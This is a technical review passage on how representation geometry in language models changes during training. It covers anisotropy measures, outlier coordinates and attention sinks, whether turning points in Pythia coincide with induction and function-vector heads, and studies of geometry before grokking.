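Suppose the vectors have 1,000 coordinates, each varying independently around zero with a variance of 1. The table shows how the measures change when one coordinate or one token becomes extreme. In the last two rows, each text has 100 tokens, and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the others and always points along the same coordinate. Top-eigenvalue share and effective rank are for centred vectors, and effective rank is computed from the eigenvalues.

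| Change to the cloud | Average cosine | Top-eigenvalue share | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 50 added to one coordinate of every vector | 0.71 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| One coordinate set to 100 in half the vectors and 0 in the rest | 0.23 | 0.71 | 13 |
| Long first token, all tokens pooled | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| Long first token, tokens averaged within each text | 0.99 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

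A coordinate that is equally large in every vector shifts all the vectors by the same amount, which raises only the average cosine. If the coordinate is large in only some vectors, it distorts all three measures, even though the other 999 coordinates haven't changed.

When researchers pool all the tokens, a first token with a large norm affects the spectrum but barely changes the average cosine, which doesn't depend on norms. If they instead average the tokens in each text, the first token adds nearly the same vector to every average, which pushes the cosines towards 1. Centring removes this shared vector, but any variation in its norm from text to text would still affect the spectrum.

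Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version of the effect for the tokens of a single text, without centring. Let M be the squared length of the first token, R the total squared length of the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. That direction carries M + αR, and the leading direction must carry at least as much, so

top share ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

If M is nine times R and α is 0.1, the top share is at least 0.91. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the actual top share was almost exactly at this lower bound. In Llama 3 8B, deleting the block output that creates the massive activation prevented the usual collapse of the spectrum in the middle layers.

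Razzhigaev and colleagues pooled all tokens, so a long first token could explain part of their mid-layer peak in anisotropy and why their curves over training rise and then level off. With the long first token in the table, the pooled top share is 0.50 when that token is 10 times as long as the others, 0.90 at 30 times and 0.99 at 100 times. The share levels off because it can't exceed 1, even if the token keeps growing. In Pythia, the massive activation appears at around step 1,000, so pooled measures may also change sharply then even if the shape of the ordinary tokens' cloud doesn't change. Recomputing the curves without the first token would test both possibilities.

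Li and colleagues' last-token measurements are less exposed to this problem. A nearest-neighbour estimate such as TwoNN is also fairly robust to a sink token, because a small group of very distant points supplies only a small share of the ratios. A coordinate that is extreme in ordinary tokens can still distort both.

#### Outlier coordinates in real models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖), so they averaged each term over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, where the average cosine was 0.89, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. In one layer of XLNet, another transformer, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. In Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed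 vector, the largest contribution from any coordinate was about 3%.

These coordinates also determined which pairs looked similar. When the researchers removed the coordinate that contributed most in XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. Li and colleagues similarly found that a model can lose its ten directions of greatest variance without losing accuracy. This applies to the final layers, however, and removing massive activations from the middle of a model can badly damage it.

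Position also had a large effect. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.62 for other tokens. A sample with many very short texts would therefore give a higher average cosine than one with a few long texts.

### Remedies

No single correction handles every kind of outlier. The next table shows the effect of the usual corrections on two of the clouds above: the one in which half the vectors have a large coordinate, and the one in which the first-token vector is long and all tokens are pooled.

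| Remedy | Large coordinate: average cosine | Large coordinate: effective rank | Long first token: effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Subtract the mean | 0.00 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Drop the first token | 0.23 | 13 | 1,000 |
| Scale each vector to length 1 | 0.23 | 240 | 984 |
| Subtract the mean and remove the top component | 0.00 | 999 | 999 |
| Standardise each coordinate | 0.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

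Dropping the first token is the simplest way to deal with a sink and leaves all the other vectors unchanged. But punctuation and line breaks can also be sinks, and the sink's position can differ between seeds, so it is safer to look for tokens with extreme norms at each checkpoint than to assume a position.

Scaling every vector to length 1 limits the influence of any one token, even if the sink hasn't been identified. It also brings the measurement closer to what the blocks of a model like Pythia receive. It can't remove a coordinate that dominates the direction of most vectors, and it discards any information in their lengths.

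Removing the mean and the leading principal components works on both kinds of outlier, but researchers must choose how many components to remove. Mu and Viswanath suggest about one for every 100 dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines between word vectors with people's ratings of word similarity, and found that removing seven components generally improved the match in models with 768 dimensions. Removing only one worked better in RoBERTa's final layer, and no number helped much in GPT-2's. The leading component may be a useful direction at an early checkpoint and an outlier at a late one, so removing it at every checkpoint could create or hide a trend.

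Standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, was the most successful method in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison. It improved agreement with people's ratings almost everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less. Both methods work well for comparing words, but they are poorly suited to tracking anisotropy, because standardising gives every coordinate the same variance and so removes part of the unevenness being measured.

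Curves over training are most informative when they show each measure computed with and without the sink tokens, alongside the norms of the sink and of a typical token. A change in direction that appears only when the sink tokens are included comes from their massive activations. If the change remains after they are excluded, it may still come from an outlier coordinate, which would show up as a large share of the total variance.

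## Do turning points coincide with new circuits and capabilities?

If a turning point remains after researchers exclude sink tokens and outlier coordinates, the shape of the cloud of representations has really changed. Several groups have noticed such changes at about the time a model learns something new, and some have concluded that the two are connected. Checking this requires knowing when in pretraining the new abilities appear, and when the parts of the network that produce them form.

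### Induction heads and function-vector heads

A circuit is a set of components that carry out a computation together. The best-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The head in the earlier layer has added a record of the preceding word, "Mrs", to the vector for "Dursley". The head in the later layer, called the induction head, attends to "Dursley" because that record matches the current word, and raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next word.

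Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, these models became much better at using earlier text. The gap between their loss at the 50th token and at the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed constant. The change was large enough to leave a bump in the training loss. One-layer models, which can't combine heads across layers, showed no such change.

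Predictions changed as one would expect if the models were copying earlier text. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Function-vector heads carry a compact description of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To identify them, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, average a head's output over many prompts that contain examples of the task. They then shuffle the answers in those prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, insert the average output, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

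Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy, the share of new questions a model answers correctly after seeing ten examples, much more than removing induction heads did. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for the gap in loss that Olsson and colleagues measured. "In-context learning" therefore refers to at least two abilities, which depend on different heads.

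In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared abruptly at about step 1,000, while function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, but no induction head had started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, which are simpler, may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

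### A timeline for Pythia

The table lists the geometric turning points alongside the circuits, capabilities and training schedule. Olsson and colleagues studied other models, so their window is converted from tokens to Pythia steps, at about 2.1 million tokens per step.

| Event | Step | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction patterns begin to influence one another more | 128 | 0.27 billion | Lee, Smith and colleagues |
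| Copying of repeated random sequences jumps | 512 to 1,000 | 1.1 to 2.1 billion | *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* |
| Sharp early fall in intrinsic dimension ends | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Lee and colleagues |
| Benchmark scores begin to rise | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Lee and colleagues |
| Induction heads appear, few-shot accuracy begins to rise | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Yin and Steinhardt |
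| Massive activation and attention sink appear | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
| Induction window in other models | 1,190 to 2,380 | 2.5 to 5 billion | Olsson and colleagues |
| Learning-rate warm-up ends | 1,430 | 3.0 billion | *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* |
| Collapse of effective rank ends | near the end of warm-up | about 3 billion | Li and colleagues |
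| Function-vector heads appear | about 16,000 | 34 billion | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Effective rank peaks | perhaps by 20,000 | up to 42 billion | inferred from Bernas and colleagues |
| Influence among induction patterns peaks | about 30,000 | 63 billion | Lee, Smith and colleagues |
| Arithmetic accuracy begins to track term frequency | after 65,000 | 136 billion | Biderman and colleagues |

The date of the peak in effective rank is the least certain, because it depends on the assumption that a decline in the MLP activations of Pythia-410M reflects the same compression that Li and colleagues found in the final layer's output.

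The date of a circuit also depends on how its appearance is defined. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, estimated how giving one token more weight in training would affect the loss on another, based on how the two losses vary together when the model's parameters shift slightly. By this measure, induction patterns start to reinforce one another at step 128 and do so most strongly near step 30,000. The induction circuit could therefore be dated to step 128, 1,000 or 30,000, depending on whether one uses its first trace, its sharp rise in attention or its greatest influence.

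Circuits can also form slowly. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model with 3 million parameters over 50,000 training steps in *Embryology of a Language Model*. The model's induction circuit formed over two successive stages, the second ending at step 17,500. A geometric turning point almost anywhere in the first third of that run could appear to coincide with the circuit's formation.

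Wang and colleagues also found a cloud of points whose shape does reflect the circuit. They described each token by 16 numbers, one per attention head, each measuring how changes in that head's weights relate to the loss on the token. In a two-dimensional projection, the cloud thickened as tokens in induction patterns separated from other tokens. These vectors are not hidden representations, but the result suggests that geometry may reveal more about a circuit when researchers choose vectors and texts that involve it.

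### Benchmark scores near step 1,000

Lee and colleagues compared the intrinsic dimension of three Pythia models with their scores on seven benchmarks, which included predicting the last word of a passage, answering school science questions and choosing the sensible way to do an everyday task. In all three models, scores began to rise rapidly at about step 1,000, as the sharp fall in intrinsic dimension ended. The researchers suggest that the geometric change can mark when a model gains abilities that require combining the meanings of words.

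The same turn appears on shuffled sentences, whose words don't combine into an overall meaning. It also appears in the linear dimension. Lee and colleagues conclude that the change is a general property of how the model processes text. A general change could also come from the rising learning rate, so the turn is less specific to language ability.

Their evidence on the difference between normal and shuffled text is stronger. Around the same step, intrinsic dimension largely stopped reflecting the number of free word choices in shuffled sentences but continued to reflect it in normal ones. Linear dimension showed no such transition. A learning-rate effect would have no obvious reason to differ between the two kinds of text, so the model probably began to process coherent sentences in a new way around then.

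Copying is unlikely to explain the change directly, because hardly any word other than "the" occurs twice in the 17-word test sentences, so induction heads have little to copy. The change and the formation of induction heads could still both follow from a more basic development. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. A model might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together.

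The start of a rise in benchmark scores is an imprecise marker. On a four-choice test, a model whose probability for the correct answer increases steadily may still score about 25% until that answer begins to overtake the others. Its score then rises, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model.

### Syntax in BERT

Chen and colleagues both observed changes in BERT that coincided in time and ran an experiment. Some BERT heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. This syntactic attention emerged abruptly, during the same sudden drop in the loss as the brief rise in intrinsic dimension. BERT then got better at judging difficult grammatical examples. Both stages were still visible on measures without a pass/fail threshold, so they weren't an artefact of scoring.

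To test whether syntactic attention was necessary, they trained more models with an extra loss term that penalised or rewarded it. When they suppressed it throughout training, the models did not develop normal grammatical ability. Brief suppression improved the final model, which suggests that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies early in training.

The experiment is good evidence that syntactic attention contributes to grammatical ability. It doesn't establish a role for intrinsic dimension, which might rise because the attention pattern changes, because the loss falls suddenly or for some other reason. Still, the timing is easier to interpret than in Pythia because the learning-rate warm-up was already over.

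### Short phrases and factual questions

Li and colleagues associate expansion with memorising short phrases and compression with learning to use longer contexts. To test this, they compared five Pythia models with an "∞-gram" model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed that run there.

They computed the rank correlation between Pythia's and the ∞-gram model's probabilities for answers in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Of the runs that the ∞-gram model found, 72% had no more than four tokens, so the correlation mostly measures how closely Pythia follows the statistics of short phrases.

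Agreement rose during expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA began to rise steeply at about that point, and most of the rise took place during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, the four-choice science test, improved through both phases.

The peak in agreement can be explained simply, without geometry. A model first learns common short phrases, which brings its predictions closer to those of the ∞-gram model. As it learns to use more of the context, its predictions become better than the ∞-gram model's and so begin to differ from them. Any successful language model should go through something like this, whatever happens to its effective rank.

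The late rise on TriviaQA may also look more abrupt than the learning behind it. If an answer has four tokens and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.4, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 0.6 this rises to 13%, and at 0.8 to 41%. Steady progress on individual tokens can therefore produce a long flat stretch and then a steep rise. SciQ doesn't require the model to produce a complete answer, which could explain why its scores rise earlier and more evenly.

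It is also unclear whether TriviaQA measures the use of long contexts. Many of its questions are short, and answering them without examples depends heavily on recalling facts. Rare facts may take longer to learn because they appear less often in the training text.

### How easily curves line up

The early events in the Pythia timeline are too close together to identify a cause from timing alone. The amount of training grows by a factor of only 2.4 between the end of the sharp fall in intrinsic dimension and the end of the window that Olsson and colleagues report. The exact timing of the events is also uncertain because Pythia has only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000.

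Plots can make the agreement look even closer. On a 10-centimetre logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, steps 1,000 and 1,430 are 3 millimetres apart, although 900 million tokens separate them. The last 89% of training takes up less than 2 centimetres. A linear axis is worse for early events because it puts everything before step 2,400 in the first 2 millimetres.

Chance matches are also common on this scale. If two unrelated events each happen at a random point on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 10,000, there is a 28% chance that they fall within a factor of two of each other. A study that compares three turning points in geometry with three new abilities has nine pairs, so it will probably find at least one match by chance.

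Slow changes cause a different problem, because any two long trends tend to correlate. Li and colleagues found correlations of −0.64 to −0.89 between effective rank and SciQ accuracy across checkpoints of the five Pythia models. Yet SciQ accuracy also improved while effective rank was rising.

For example, suppose accuracy rises by the same amount at each of 20 checkpoints, while effective rank rises by one per checkpoint from 111 to 115 over the first five, then falls by one per checkpoint to 100. Their correlation is −0.93 overall but +1 over the first five checkpoints. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, replacing accuracy with the step number would give the same correlations.

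The reported p-values, the smallest about two in ten million, don't solve this problem. A standard test treats checkpoints as independent observations, but neighbouring checkpoints of a single model are very similar. Correlating the changes between checkpoints would be more informative than correlating the levels, because it would remove much of the shared trend. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are primarily correlational.

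### Does any turn match function-vector heads?

The peak in effective rank is the only geometric turning point that might fall near step 16,000. If it does, compression would begin around the time function-vector heads appear. This could be interpreted as models shifting from copying phrases to performing more abstract tasks, but the timing alone would not establish that.

The dates are too uncertain to link the peak to these heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints per model, so the heads may have appeared well before or after step 16,000. The heads then strengthened gradually for the rest of training, so there is no sharp change to match with the peak. The intrinsic dimension of Pythia-6.9B keeps rising through this period, so it gives no evidence of a turning point either.

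Another slow trend resembles the growth of function-vector heads just as closely. In Pythia-410M, three massive coordinates come to dominate the sink token's norm between step 16,000 and the end of training. This resemblance is no reason to think that massive activations create function-vector heads.

Pythia-70M could help test whether compression depends on function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores in this model and suggest that it may be too small for the heads to emerge. If its effective rank rises and falls as it does in larger models, compression doesn't depend on these heads. If compression is missing, the link would become more plausible, though the model's small size could explain why both are absent.

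### Experiments that could separate the causes

Changing when one event occurs and checking whether the timing of the others also changes would be much more informative than examining existing curves more closely. The next table gives the expected results for the early turn in effective rank if it depends on the learning-rate schedule or on induction heads.

| Change to training | If the turn depends on the schedule | If the turn depends on induction heads |
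|---|---|---|
| Double the length of warm-up | moves to about step 2,860 | moves with the heads, perhaps to step 1,400 |
| Make induction heads form earlier | stays in place | moves earlier |
| Use a one-layer model | still happens | disappears |
| Repeat the run with new random seeds | stays near the same step | varies with the heads |

#### Moving the warm-up

A longer warm-up would also delay the heads, because the model would learn more slowly at first. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, that sum is proportional to s²/W after s steps of a linear warm-up lasting W steps. Doubling W would therefore multiply the steps needed to form the heads by √2, from about step 1,000 to step 1,414, while the end of warm-up would come twice as late. The two predictions differ enough to test if the run has frequent checkpoints.

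None of the studies described here varied the warm-up while tracking both geometry and circuits. Olsson and colleagues report that the induction window in their models didn't coincide with any scheduled change in warm-up, learning rate or weight decay. This makes it unlikely that the end of warm-up triggers induction heads, but doesn't explain the geometric turn.

In OLMo 2 7B, warm-up ends at about step 2,000, after 8.4 billion tokens. If its induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, they appear earlier, between about steps 600 and 1,200. Several early checkpoints fall in this interval. Measuring induction scores and effective rank at each of them would show whether the collapse ends when the heads form or continues until warm-up ends.

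This model's repetitive text at step 1,000, which Li and colleagues attribute to the collapse, also falls within that interval. A model that had just learned to copy and could do little else might also get stuck in loops, because each repetition would give its induction heads another example to copy.

#### Moving the circuit

Several experiments have already shifted the timing of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention keys so that each token's key was a learned mixture of its own and the previous token's:

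new keyⱼ = σ(α) keyⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) keyⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. The change lets a head access the previous token directly, without needing an earlier layer. One-layer models then learned to use longer contexts, and models with two or more layers learned to do so earlier than usual. These results support a causal link between induction heads and the ability to use longer contexts, most strongly in small models.

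Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, delayed the formation of the induction circuit in two-layer models that learned to label images from two examples. They switched off all but one of the eight second-layer heads from the start of training. Whichever head remained, the model eventually learned the task almost perfectly, but later than a model with all eight. The delay depended on which head remained, even though every model started from the same random weights.

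Training data can also affect when induction heads form. Lee, Smith and colleagues gave induction patterns more weight while training a small language model. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more when done just as the circuit began to form than when done earlier. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that batch size, context length and the frequency of repeated word pairs affect when the heads form. Batch size is a less clean way to shift the timing because it also changes gradient noise.

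These experiments tracked losses, attention and influence, but not effective rank or intrinsic dimension. Repeating one of them with frequent geometric measurements would directly test whether turning points coincide with new circuits. Singh and colleagues' design is especially suitable because it delays the circuit by different amounts without changing the data or the learning rate. But the small image-labelling task might not produce the same geometric phases as language, so a small language model would be a better subject.

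One-layer language models would need even less compute. If their effective rank falls, rises and falls again, those turns can't require induction heads. The toy model of Li and colleagues, which has no attention, is already some evidence that the later turn doesn't require them.

#### Repeating the seeds

*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs to the original suite, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. It finds that performance, representations and training dynamics are generally consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. Wang and colleagues also found similar development across four seeds of their small model. This consistency makes it less likely that a turning point is an accident of one run, but it also leaves little variation for separating causes.

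If induction heads formed at step 800 in one run and step 950 in another, checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 would place both in the same gap and could not show whether the geometric turn had moved with them. New runs with a checkpoint every 20 or 50 steps up to step 3,000 would solve this problem and add little to the cost of training small models. They could also test whether the order Billa reports, with geometric change before better performance, holds around the time induction heads form.

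## Does geometry change before behaviour, and does it cause the change?

Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to establish the order of events near step 1,000. Billa avoided this by training new models and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000. In nearly every case, effective rank reached its lowest point before the model learned a hard task. But the experiment's definition of a hard task almost guarantees that order, and even if the geometry did change first, that wouldn't show that it caused the learning. Testing for causation requires experiments that alter the geometry, and most of these use small networks trained on arithmetic.

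### Eight tasks in six small models

Billa trained six decoders, with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at the same time. Each task had three levels of difficulty, which gives 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for at least three checkpoints. The models learned 142 of the 144 combinations. The smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, and Billa stopped training the largest model before it was likely to learn this. The table shows the step at which the smallest and largest models learned each task at the middle level.

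| Task | 405,000 parameters | 151 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a list | 700 | 400 |
| Reversing a list | 700 | 400 |
| Comparing two numbers | 400 | 100 |
| Parity of a string of bits | 900 | 900 |
| Sorting | 1,100 | 500 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 3,400 |

Billa calls the first five tasks easy and the last three hard, based on how early the models learned them.

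Billa tracked the singular-value version of effective rank in the last layer, separately for each task. It fell sharply for every task in every model between steps 200 and 1,000, then recovered.

The lowest effective rank, or floor, depended on the task. For modular arithmetic it was about 2.0 at every model size, while for multiplication it rose with size. Billa suggests that modular arithmetic needs at least two dimensions because remainders can be arranged in a circle. However, most of the models reached this floor thousands of steps before they could do the task, so they need not have formed a circle by then. An effective rank of 2.0 can also come from one direction with 85% of the total singular value and six equally sharing the other 15%, rather than from two equal directions. Without centring, the large direction could be the offset of the representations' mean from the origin.

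The collapse was deepest near the output. In all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked, effective rank at the low point was lower in the last layer than in the first. For modular arithmetic in an eight-layer model, it fell to 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. After the model had learned the task, the middle layers recovered but the last layer stayed compressed. Billa describes the collapse as spreading from the output towards the input, perhaps because the layers nearest the output receive the strongest gradients. However, these measurements don't show that later layers collapse earlier.

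Billa also froze one of the smallest model's two layers for the first 1,000 steps. The model learned three-digit addition 14,000 steps later when the output layer was frozen and 8,000 steps earlier when the input layer was frozen. With another random seed, freezing either layer delayed it. Even with no layer frozen, this model learned three-digit addition at step 7,500 in the main experiment and at step 19,500 in this one. Billa accepts that the freezing experiment gives no reliable evidence about causes.

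### What a probe can extract

To test whether a model's vectors contain information that the model can't yet use, Billa trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct next character from the last layer's vector. Just before the smallest model learned two-digit addition, it answered 43% of problems correctly, while the probe predicted 75% of characters correctly. Billa takes gaps like this as evidence that the vectors contain the answer before the model can produce it.

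These percentages aren't comparable, because the model is scored on whether it gets every character of an answer right, while the probe is scored on each character separately. A model that gets each digit right 75% of the time, with independent errors, gets a three-digit answer right 42% of the time. By the same calculation, the probe's 76% on multiplication would become 44%, the same as the model's score. For these tasks, the probe may extract nothing that the model wasn't already using.

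Copying is a better case. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five characters, it got no answers right, while the probe got 81% of characters right, enough for about 35% of whole answers. But a probe is trained on correct answers, and Billa notes that on some tasks it scores well even when the model's weights are random, so part of its accuracy comes from its own training.

### Comparison with four other measures

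In the smallest model, Billa also tracked four measures of the gradients and the loss. These include the effective rank of the gradients across individual examples, their effective rank across batches, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which gives the steepest curvature at the current weights.

The last is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss in the neighbourhood. As ε shrinks,

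V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and λ is the LLC. If the loss near its minimum is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², and w₂ makes no difference, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A low LLC means that the model has few directions in which its weights must be set precisely. Billa estimated it by letting the weights wander near a checkpoint under noisy gradient descent and measuring the average rise in loss.

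| Measure | Hard cases where its turning point came first | Billa's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of representations | 8 of 8 | clear signal |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 8 of 8 | noisy |
| Gradient rank across batches | 8 of 8 | noisy |
| Gradient rank across examples | 3 of 8 | usually too late |
| LLC | not scored | no distinct event |

Billa concludes that only effective rank is a reliable precursor, but the comparison with the LLC is uneven. The LLC peaked at about step 400 and then declined continuously. Billa counted the minimum of effective rank as a turning point but did not count the LLC's peak as one. If the peak had counted, the LLC would also have scored 8 of 8, because the smallest model learned nothing in the hard group before step 1,600.

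### Why the order is nearly guaranteed

Billa reports that effective rank changed before behaviour for 100% of hard tasks, in all six models and with three random seeds, counting only the middle of three difficulty levels. Across all three levels, this happened in eight of nine cases (89%) in each of the models with 25 and 85 million parameters. The exception was probably single-digit multiplication, which these models learned by steps 900 and 500 respectively, while the collapse was still under way.

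A rate near 100% would be likely even if effective rank had nothing to do with learning. The collapse happens in the first 1,000 steps for every task, and the hard tasks are the ones that models take thousands of steps to learn, so almost anything that happens that early will come first. For example, the learning-rate warm-up in these runs ends at step 1,000, and at the middle level this also comes before models learn any of the hard tasks.

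A stricter test is whether differences in effective rank predict differences in learning. Early effective rank put an easy task and a hard task in the right order 93% of the time, but it did no better than chance when both were easy or both were hard. It therefore separates two groups that Billa had already defined by their timing, but doesn't predict which hard task a model will learn next.

The order also depends on how one decides when a task has been learned. As an alternative to accuracy, Billa used the point at which the log-probability of the correct answer had made half of its total improvement. By that standard, effective rank reached its floor first in only 22% of hard cases in the 85-million-parameter model. Billa objects that accuracy was at most 15% at that point, so the model couldn't yet do the task. That is a fair reason to define ability by accuracy, but the larger models'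 predictions had still often improved substantially before effective rank reached its floor.

### One late ability in Pythia

Billa repeated the analysis on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using seven sets of prompts on subjects such as grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge. Effective rank fell by 50% to 90% on every set and reached its floor between steps 32 and 256. That is well before induction heads appear, at about step 1,000, and much earlier than the end of learning-rate warm-up, which is roughly when the collapse that Li and colleagues describe seems to end. The two studies used different texts and different versions of effective rank, and either difference could explain why their timings disagree.

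Geometry did not change before behaviour on any of the seven sets, which Billa attributes to the sets being easy for these models. Billa then screened seven more benchmarks and found one that Pythia-2.8B learned late, a logical deduction task that requires working out an order from several clues. The model's accuracy on this task was zero up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Effective rank on the same prompts fell to its lowest value at step 32, after 67 million tokens, and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports that geometry led behaviour by about 49,000 steps.

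Such a long lead weakens the case for a connection. At step 32, the learning rate was about 2% of its peak, and the model had barely begun to learn. Pythia-410M went through the same collapse, also with a floor at step 32, but its accuracy on the task never passed 28% and later fell to 4%. An early collapse therefore doesn't indicate that a model will acquire the ability. Effective rank on these prompts also declined gradually after step 1,000, and a change in that decline just before accuracy rose would be better evidence of a connection than the floor.

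Billa's study is still a good description of early training. The collapse and recovery appear for every task and with every seed, in models that differ in size by a factor of 370, and ranking the prompt sets by effective rank gives nearly the same order in Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Models learned the easy tasks, copying and comparing, during the collapse, so they don't need to regain a high effective rank before they can learn anything.

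### Geometry before grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples thousands of steps before it generalises, which leaves more time for geometry to change before behaviour does. The usual task is modular addition, where the network trains on some of the possible sums and must predict the rest.

*Less is More* describes an experiment with a two-layer transformer and addition modulo 197. The researchers estimated local dimension by applying TwoNN separately to neighbourhoods of 64 token vectors and averaging the results. This dimension rose in the first few thousand steps of every run. It then fell in the runs that later generalised, but stayed roughly flat in those that trained on only 10% or 15% of the sums and never generalised.

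The measurements used only training examples, yet they distinguished runs with nearly identical training accuracy. It is less clear whether local dimension fell before grokking began. On a poster about *Less is More*, the researchers describe the fall as anticipating grokking, but in the paper they say it coincided with the start of the rise in validation accuracy. The two groups of runs also used different amounts of training data, which might affect local dimension directly.

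In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) report that geometry changed before behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with 128 dimensions on addition modulo 97 and tracked the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues, divided by its maximum, ln 128. Over ten runs, this entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 when the model generalised, equivalent to a fall in effective rank from about 44 to 19. In every run, entropy fell rapidly before the model generalised, by 1,020 steps on average.

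The paper reports that entropy always drops below a critical threshold of 0.609 before the model generalises. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 at that point, and entropy was still falling, so those above 0.609 generalised before they reached the threshold.

In these runs, entropy started to fall at about step 200, fell rapidly about 1,000 steps before generalisation at step 14,360, and kept falling slowly afterwards. Geometry would therefore change long before behaviour if the change is dated from the start of the decline, slightly before if dated from its steepest part, and after if dated from its end. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) similarly reports that the effective rank of weight matrices is still settling when a network generalises.

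### Changing the geometry during training

To test for a cause, Truong and colleagues replaced each example's representation at every training step with a mixture of 90% of that vector and 10% of another example's. This delayed generalisation from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average. When they also rescaled the weights to keep the weight norm the same as in ordinary training, generalisation occurred at step 22,664 on average, and 28 of 30 runs generalised. A change in weight norm therefore isn't needed to explain the delay.

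The experiment doesn't isolate entropy, however. If the two vectors come from unrelated examples, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so the normalised eigenvalues and their entropy stay the same. But mixing directly contaminates each vector with information about a different sum, which could slow learning regardless of the geometry. Truong and colleagues report that mixing kept entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten runs still generalised. In a network without attention, entropy collapsed but the network never generalised. They don't claim full causation.

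#### A penalty on weak directions

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, changed the spectrum more directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ × Σ μⱼ, summed over j > d*

Here the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of a hidden layer's covariance matrix in descending order, d* is a target number of dimensions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages variance outside the d* directions with the most variance. Kazanskii switched the penalty on after the network had fitted its training data. In most of the tests on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks without attention, this was at step 2,000. The table gives the average number of steps to generalisation with the best settings for each task.

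| Network and task | Without penalty | With penalty | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, modular addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52 times |
| MLP, modular division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39 times |
| MLP, combining permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23 times |
| Transformer, modular addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0 times |
| Transformer, modular division | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8 times |
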